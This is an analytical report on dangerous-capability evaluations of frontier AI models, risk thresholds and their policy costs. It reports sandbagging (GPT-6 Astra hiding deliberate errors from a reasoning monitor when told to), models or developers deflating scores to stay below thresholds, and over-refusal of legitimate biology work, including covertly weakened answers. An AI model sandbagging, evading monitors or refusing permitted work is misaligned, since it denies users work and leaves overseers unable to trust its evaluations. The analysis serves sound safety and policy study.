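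The Nova models' benchmark scores give a rough idea of which abilities rise together. Between Nova 1.0 Pro and Nova 2.0 Lite, scores rose from 34% to 49% for troubleshooting protocols, from 11% to 24% for finding mistakes in them, and from 15% to 29% on the Virology Capabilities Test. Knowledge of hazardous chemistry rose from 63% to 71%, while knowledge of hazardous biology stayed at about 82%. Nova 2.0 Lite also did 7.5% better on a set of hacking puzzles, mostly by solving more of the easy ones. These results suggest that practical skill improved more than stored knowledge. However, Nova Premier, another earlier model, had already scored within two points of Nova 2.0 Lite on every biology test, so the pattern depends on which models are compared.

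Other developers cover a similar set of domains. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* assessed 18 models in July 2025 against "yellow lines", which call for stronger safeguards, and "red lines", which call for a halt. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed those for biology and chemistry. The AI company Reflection published its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) with its first open-weight model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its tests in the most detail.

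| Report | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | Radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* | Troubleshooting and hazardous knowledge | Hazardous knowledge | Hacking puzzles and simulated attacks | No section |
| Krishna and colleagues | Knowledge, troubleshooting and the planning exercise | Knowledge, chemical images and the planning exercise | Knowledge, hacking puzzles and practice networks | The planning exercise only |
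| OpenAI | Four troubleshooting tests and four main design tests | Judged from the biology tests | Exploit tests, some on real software | No category |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Own section | Own section | Own section and an outside evaluation | No section |

OpenAI uses biological risk to judge chemical risk because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. That is a reason to spend more effort on biology, but it doesn't make biology a good guide to chemistry, and the ratings of 19% and 69% suggest that biology may be a poor guide.

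Amazon found one clear signal of uplift, in the radiological domain, where it had no automated test. The signal emerged only because hundreds of people took part in an expensive exercise that few developers could repeat for every release.

There is even less evidence on nuclear weapons. Even the planning exercise covered only acquiring material and smuggling it across a border. Gupta and colleagues explain that introductory courses teach little about weapon design and that no ordinary course covers smuggling. The exercise therefore measured how well a model helps with theft and transport, which has little to do with forming hypotheses or designing experiments.

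Its threshold also depends on very few cases. Of 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of the most dangerous nuclear materials, the authorities recovered the material in 19. The team counted the other four as successes, a rate of 17%. Because there are so few cases, the 95% interval is wide, about 7% to 37%, and thefts that nobody detected are not included. The model-assisted plans scored 8%, which is below the threshold but inside that interval.

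Developers may have good reasons to put nuclear testing last, since a model can't supply fissile material. But the existing tests can't show whether better research skill would help a state or a well-funded group that already had fissile material. A harder test would need people who understand weapon design, and governments keep most of that knowledge secret.

### When OpenAI's models crossed its thresholds

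The dates on which OpenAI's models reached its risk thresholds are sometimes treated as evidence about whether risks in different domains rise together. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025 and as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), Terra reached the same level by late October at a tenth of Astra's price per token.

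No laboratory appears to have since declared that a model reached the top biological level. OpenAI kept both GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra at High, and Anthropic has not placed Claude Opus 5 at its higher level. Cybersecurity went from High to Critical in seven months, while biology was still at High after 16 months, when GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

A single ability behind both domains could produce these dates if the thresholds were set at different levels, so the dates don't show that cyber ability is improving much faster. Suppose this ability stood at 40 points in July 2025 and rises by two points a month. If High in biology requires 40 points, High in cybersecurity 54 and Critical in cybersecurity 68, the model reaches the three thresholds in July 2025, February 2026 and September 2026. If Critical in biology requires 90 points, the model won't reach it until August 2027.

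The real thresholds differ in how demanding they are. High in biology requires meaningful help for novices with known threats, while Critical in cybersecurity requires a model to attack well-protected systems by itself. OpenAI also treated GPT-6 Astra as High in biology partly as a precaution, and says further laboratory studies could change that conclusion. A precautionary rating dates from when a company could no longer rule the ability out, which may be well before a model has it.

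The limits on individual tests are uncertain too. In one test for Critical, a model predicts how mutations change the function of a human protein. OpenAI set the limit at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, but it calls the limit preliminary and says it was difficult to set. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40.

### The same two models in different domains

Scores from the same pair of models are better evidence than dates because they don't depend on where a company sets its thresholds. The system card compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on tests run by OpenAI and two outside groups, Irregular and SecureBio. The score for specialised biology includes the correction that Infobae reported.

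| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 15.0% | 38.1% |
| Exploiting flaws in software similar to OpenAI's own | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| Reproducing biological AI tools from papers (share of published performance) | 69% | 83% |
| Predicting how mutations affect a human protein (R²) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Predicting how well gene-therapy virus shells assemble (rank correlation) | 0.529 | 0.528 |
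| Questions about human pathogens | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| Questions in highly specialised biology | 67.6% | 59.2% |

Cyber scores showed very large gains, while most biology scores fell or barely changed. The clearest gain in biology was in reproducing AI tools, the task most like software engineering. The gains seem to depend more on the type of task than on the subject.

The next release followed a similar pattern. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code on the target in 53.5% of attempts on a test of recent browser flaws, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biology.

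These comparisons are evidence against the idea that one gain raises every risk by a similar amount. They are weaker evidence against a smaller gain shared across domains, because some of the biology questions may be too easy or too flawed to show one. Low scores are also less trustworthy than high ones, because a model can deliberately underperform. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a set of hazard questions and hide it, a monitor reading the model's reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Nobody has shown that Astra underperformed unprompted in the biology tests, but OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably detect this.

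### Is the cyber gain research ability?

Some of the cyber work closely resembles research. In one of OpenAI's tests, experts gave GPT-6 Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and standard tools, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this version of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release, a task similar to adapting a protocol for a new laboratory.

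Britain's AI Security Institute has reported a similar result. Its staff spent five months building a simulated company network, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it on all 12 attempts, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. The model used experimental methods that the institute had not previously seen from an AI. An average run took 15 hours and cost about $168. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and the network had no security team watching for intruders. GPT-6 Astra had also succeeded every time, though more slowly, while OpenAI's earlier models never did.

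However, quick feedback could explain much of this success. A test shows within seconds whether a program runs the attacker's code. Suppose each idea a model tries has a 3% chance of working. If it can test 100 ideas in a day on a computer, there is a 95% chance that at least one will work. In a laboratory where each test takes a week, a model with the same research ability would have a 22% chance after eight weeks.

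Now suppose that better research skill doubles the chance for each idea to 6%. Success on the computer rises from 95% to almost 100%, while success in the laboratory rises from 22% to 39%, so the laboratory now gets most of the benefit. If research ability keeps improving, its largest effects may therefore come in the slow sciences, after cyber scores have stopped rising. A developer would be seriously mistaken to take flat cyber scores as a sign that all the risks had levelled off.

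Stored knowledge also contributes. In one exploit test, GPT-6 Astra failed to use the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different published flaw in the same software. OpenAI warns that such recall may have inflated the model's perfect score on that test, so it also built a version with flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

OpenAI's ratings for AI research are further evidence that cyber skill can exceed research ability. GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity while still below High in AI self-improvement. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 50.5% on the test of recent browser flaws, only three points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, yet thezvi quotes OpenAI as rating only Astra, of the two, High in self-improvement. If general research ability explained the cyber results, one would expect the two models to be closer in AI research too. But these thresholds also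 differ in how hard they are to reach, and Sol may have narrowly missed High.

Researchers could better separate these explanations by giving several models the same unfamiliar software, allowing unlimited tests in some runs and only five in others, then repeating the experiment in a simulated biology laboratory. If the models that were best at finding software flaws lost most of their lead when limited to five tests, quick feedback would explain much of their success. If they kept their lead and also did best in the biology simulation under the same limit, that would be good evidence of a research skill that carries over between domains.

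## How a research-ability threshold would work, and what it would cost

Setting a threshold on research ability requires deciding what to measure, what level counts as too high, and what happens to a model that reaches it. The consequence could be more testing in each weapons domain, limited access to some of the model's functions, or no release.

How accurate the measure has to be depends on what a high score leads to. If it only leads to more tests, a false alarm wastes some of the developer's time and money, but if it leads to a ban, a false alarm keeps a useful and harmless model from everyone.

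### A general test that leads to specific ones

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers whose models are well behind the best ones, lets a developer treat a model as safe from catastrophic risk without expensive testing if three conditions hold. The model must score below a general capability threshold on every benchmark in a list, and below "pre-hazard" thresholds on cheap tests related to biology, cyberattacks and AI research. The developer must also not have specially trained it on chemical or biological data. If any condition fails, the developer has to start more intensive work on each hazard, including more testing.

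METR leaves the threshold scores blank for developers to fill in, but gives reference scores as a guide. For ProtocolQA, it lists 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview, 57.4% for GPT-4o and 79% for the experts. METR wants the pre-hazard levels to be well below all of these scores. A developer might therefore choose 45%, which would trigger further tests long before a model matched an expert.

The reference models date from 2024, and by late 2026 even a model a year behind the leaders would probably exceed most levels based on them. Developers could raise the levels as the leading models improve, to keep the exemption useful for small companies and universities. But raising them is safe only if somebody has shown that the earlier leading models were harmless.

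In the next stage, the template sets separate thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, advanced cyberattacks and automated AI research, each with its own security and deployment requirements. The developer looks for tasks that any model with the dangerous ability could almost certainly do, then tries hard to get its own model to do them. If the model still fails, that is good evidence that it lacks the ability. The developer repeats this at least every six months, and for any model trained with at least four times the effective computing power of the last one it tested.

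If the developer can't rule out a dangerous ability and lacks the safeguards that ability requires, it must halt development and deployment until it has them. A high general score therefore never stops a release by itself, but only requires the developer to look for specific dangers.

METR's example benchmarks for general capability cover factual questions, mathematics and programming, but not scientific research. To turn the template into a threshold on research ability, a developer could replace these benchmarks with tests of literature review, experimental design and protocol adaptation in several sciences. It would also have to decide which tools the model may use during the tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that combining general models with specialised biological tools may create abilities that are not apparent when either is tested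 alone. Testing a model without such tools could therefore underestimate its research ability when it has them.

Covering more sciences makes false alarms more likely, because METR's rule requires a model to stay below every level. If a harmless model had a 10% chance of exceeding each of five unrelated benchmarks, it would have a 41% chance of exceeding at least one (1 − 0.9⁵). Requiring high scores in two or three sciences would reduce false alarms, but it could miss a model that was unusually good at only one.

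### False alarms and missed models

In a hypothetical year, developers release 20 models, 4 of which are hazardous, meaning they would significantly help someone build a weapon. A trigger based on research ability flags 90% of the hazardous models and 40% of the others. On average, it flags 10 models, of which 3.6 are hazardous (4 × 0.9) and 6.4 are not (16 × 0.4).

If developers can't release flagged models, nearly two-thirds of the models they hold back will be harmless. If they only have to run domain tests on those models, most of the harmless ones will be released after a delay. The table assumes that domain tests catch 80% of the hazardous models tested and wrongly fail 10% of the harmless ones, and that their errors are independent of the trigger's.

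| Policy | Harmless models restricted | Hazardous models released without restriction | Models that need domain tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban every flagged model | 6.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Test flagged models and restrict those that fail | 0.6 | 1.1 | 10 |
| Test all 20 and restrict those that fail | 1.6 | 0.8 | 20 |

Testing only the flagged models halves the work but misses slightly more of the hazardous ones than testing all 20. A lower trigger would narrow that gap. If it caught 99% of the hazardous models and wrongly flagged 70% of the rest, developers would test about 15 models and release 0.8 hazardous ones without restriction, almost the same as with testing all 20. The trigger for testing should therefore be low, as METR recommends, even though that means more false alarms.

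A ban stops an average of 0.72 more hazardous models than testing the flagged ones does, but it also blocks 5.76 more harmless ones. Leaving aside the cost of the tests, the ban is better only if the net harm from releasing a hazardous model is more than eight times the good from releasing a harmless one (5.76 ÷ 0.72). Someone who thinks a hazardous model could contribute to a pandemic might well believe the harm is that large. The case for a ban is also stronger where domain tests are poor, as they are for nuclear weapon design. If the tests caught only half of the hazardous models, the required ratio would fall from eight to about three. But the ban would prevent much less harm if a rival soon released a similar model.

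Limited access falls between these policies. A flagged model stays available for most work, while the developer blocks some functions or reserves them for vetted users. The harm from a false alarm depends on how much the developer blocks. CSIS recommends that safeguards target the particular barrier that AI is weakening, which would favour narrow limits chosen after domain tests. Developers that publish their model's weights can't limit access this way.

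Companies have generally made a ban depend on safeguards as well as ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 companies' policies as of December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its own. Nine of them included conditions for halting deployment. METR describes these as commitments to stop if dangerous abilities appear before adequate safeguards do, so a company with adequate safeguards could still release a very capable model.

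### What the law uses as a trigger

The European Union's AI Act uses general ability as a trigger for extra duties on developers. These duties apply to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations), although a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Act doesn't ban such models, but it requires developers to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

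The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, lists specific dangers, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. METR quotes the code's requirement that developers define risk tiers for each. The tiers must be measurable and based on a model's capabilities, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached. A developer could use research ability to define a tier for biological weapons, for instance, but a tier for science in general would not correspond to any danger on the list. Developers will also need to add higher tiers as their models improve, so that there is always one the model has not reached.

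California's Senate Bill 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that includes thresholds, at levels they choose, for judging whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The law defines that risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also have one of several listed causes, such as expert-level help from a model in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

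New York's RAISE Act similarly uses training computation to help decide which models it covers, and its listed harms include those caused by the same four kinds of weapon.

All three laws resemble METR's template in using a rough general measure to determine who must look for danger and a list of particular harms to determine what they look for. None uses a score for research ability. Computation is much easier to verify than such a score, and Ren and colleagues found that it predicted models' hazardous knowledge about as well as overall capability did. However, computation doesn't show whether a developer filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, or what tools users will connect to the model.

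### What limits on biology have cost scientists

Claude Fable 5's biology filter is a well-documented example of limited access. Anthropic made the filter very broad at launch because it judged that the model could give a malicious person significant uplift. The company says waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Limiting access instead let programmers and physicists use the model immediately, while the restrictions mostly affected people with biology questions.

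Some of these questions were ordinary, and the people who asked them waited about two months for the narrower filter. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, the blocking became a running joke, with one observer quipping that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Opus 5 answered the blocked questions instead, so users lost only the difference between the two models' answers. No published study appears to have measured how much that difference delayed research.

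Users also need to know when a limit applies. Anthropic restricted Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, but at first did not tell users when the restriction applied. A scientist could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best work. After complaints, the company made these safeguards visible and apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

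Two studies directly measured refusals of legitimate biology work. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* summarises a test that included 61 routine tasks adapted from published research. Refusal rates on these tasks ranged from 7% to 74% across 16 combinations of a model and the software that ran it as an agent. With GPT-5.5, the provider's filter stopped 40% of the tasks, while the model itself declined 4%. Many refusals of legitimate work may therefore come from filters that companies can adjust without retraining the model.

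The full paper, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), reports that 14 subject-matter experts wrote the tasks, so the tasks should resemble real work. However, LatchBio's partners in the project were critics of strict refusals. One of them, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, describes his daily experience of using leading models for bioengineering as "one of frustration". The choice of tasks may have affected the overall refusal rates, but it does not easily explain why the rates varied so much between models given the same tasks.

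*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested what models refuse, using 47 sets of three questions that ask for help with the same protein-design task but change the target. One target is a harmless human protein, one comes from a dangerous organism, and one is a toxin or comes from an organism under the strictest controls. The team gave the 141 questions to 19 models, five times each. The models refused 30.2% of the time overall, but the rates for individual models ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

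The 30.2% includes refusals of the most sensitive questions, some of which a cautious developer might reasonably block, so it is not an error rate. Weidener and colleagues therefore subtract a model's refusal rate on the harmless questions from its rate on the most sensitive ones. A model that refuses 95% of the sensitive questions and 90% of the harmless ones scores only 0.05. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked seventh for refusals overall. A strict model can therefore block a lot of harmless research and still be worse than a more permissive one at distinguishing it from sensitive work.

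Refusals are also more disruptive when a model runs a whole project. Protein design often has four stages: predicting a structure, generating a backbone, designing a sequence and checking the result in a simulation. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any stage stops the work. If a model refused each stage 10% of the time, independently of the others, about a third of projects would stop (1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%).

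These drawbacks all come from limits on one science. A limit on experimental design in general would also affect chemists, physicists and engineers. It would make sense only if the developer could not tell from domain tests which fields were dangerous, or had no time to run them.

### The scientists Anthropic blocked

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which researchers had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company banned the accounts. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* notes that the people involved were working scientists and that Anthropic did not claim they had intended harm. The company withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them in danger. The New York Times' *Anthropic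 says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* adds that Anthropic was uncertain about their aims.

The cases included a lot of ordinary research help. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft a grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the statistical plan and what to do if the experiments failed. The proposed work could have helped someone make a virus weaker or more dangerous. Anthropic's filter let the request through because the application was about weakening the virus. In two other cases, researchers worked on compounds that might have become medicines or poisons. The filter mostly allowed that work too, because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons.

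A test of research skill would not have distinguished these projects from harmless ones, because the skill is dual-use. Credentials would not have done so either, since the users were real scientists and at least two of the projects belonged to state-supported research programmes. Even an honest scientist may not know what the work is for. Anthropic's example is the Soviet bioweapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

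Anthropic still wants companies to collect more information about users' accounts and institutions. It concludes that a filter alone "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" in highly technical areas, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. This fits the cases if credentials count as one piece of evidence. In one, Anthropic investigated a blocked grant application partly because apparently civilian researchers planned to do the work at a military institute. That affiliation justified a closer look but did not prove what the researchers intended.

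The disclosure is weak evidence that anyone was building a weapon. Outsiders can't check the cases without names, and Anthropic chose them as notable examples. In at least two cases, Anthropic said it banned the users because they were in regions where it does not offer its models. It also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. CBS News reports that Anthropic said the five cases "provide evidence of capability", but the company's report uses that phrase for laboratory-style evaluations of models, not for the cases.

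One case suggests that limited access can reduce uplift. A researcher spent several weeks planning risky virus experiments with Claude, but Anthropic's filters limited the work to two of its weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help with analysis, ideas and study design, and much less help than its better models could have given. Anthropic is judging its own safeguards, but its estimate fits the evidence that experts gain most from models that are good at hard problems.

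One finding in the same report supports using a general measure. Developers sometimes use distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says that in its own research, models trained this way could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied answers contained little about either subject. If that is right, blocking answers about hazardous biology doesn't fully contain the risk, because a rival could train a model to copy the reasoning in harmless answers and release that model without the blocks. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping such copying, so an independent team should repeat the experiment.

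### Keeping a score below the line

A developer could keep its model below a threshold by training it to fail the kinds of question used in the test. The temptation is probably greater for research ability than for hazardous knowledge, because scientists pay for research skill, while few customers would miss the hazardous facts. Lowering only the test score would therefore cost the developer much less than reducing the skill itself.

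Regulators could make this harder by having outsiders write fresh questions for each release. They could also compare the result with the scores a company advertises. If a model leads the published science benchmarks but does badly on the threshold test, its developer should have to explain why.

A model might also underperform without its developer's help, and it would not have to fail conspicuously. If the threshold were 65%, a model able to answer 70% of the questions could score 63% by deliberately missing one in ten of those questions. Testers can't count on noticing this, since GPT-6 Astra hid most of its deliberate errors from OpenAI's monitor when told to do so.

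Test scores may understate a model's abilities, so METR's template calls for developers to work as hard to bring those abilities out as a malicious person with full access to the model's weights and code might. This includes training the model further on the tasks (even harmful ones), improving its prompts, giving it the best tools and having several copies work together. Further training can bring back hazardous knowledge that a developer has only suppressed, so it may also recover a research skill that the model or its developer has hidden.

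METR's template also lets a developer argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing its general capabilities with those of a model that has already been tested. Testers could use the same comparison to look for hidden skill. If two models did equally well at mathematics, coding and reading, but one was far worse at designing experiments, the testers would have reason to examine the weaker result.

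METR found that, as of December 2025, seven of the 12 company policies included a commitment to bring out a model's full capabilities in testing. The policies of xAI and Magic did not, even though METR describes both as relying heavily on benchmark scores, which are the easiest results to manipulate.

Developers have more reason to manipulate a score when crossing the threshold has worse consequences for them. Extra tests might delay a release by a few weeks, while a ban could prevent it altogether. In the example with 20 releases, the ban stopped most hazardous models because the trigger caught 90% of them. If developers responded to the ban by lowering their models' scores, and the trigger then caught only 60%, they would release 1.6 hazardous models without restriction, compared with 1.1 if a high score led only to domain tests and the trigger still caught 90%.
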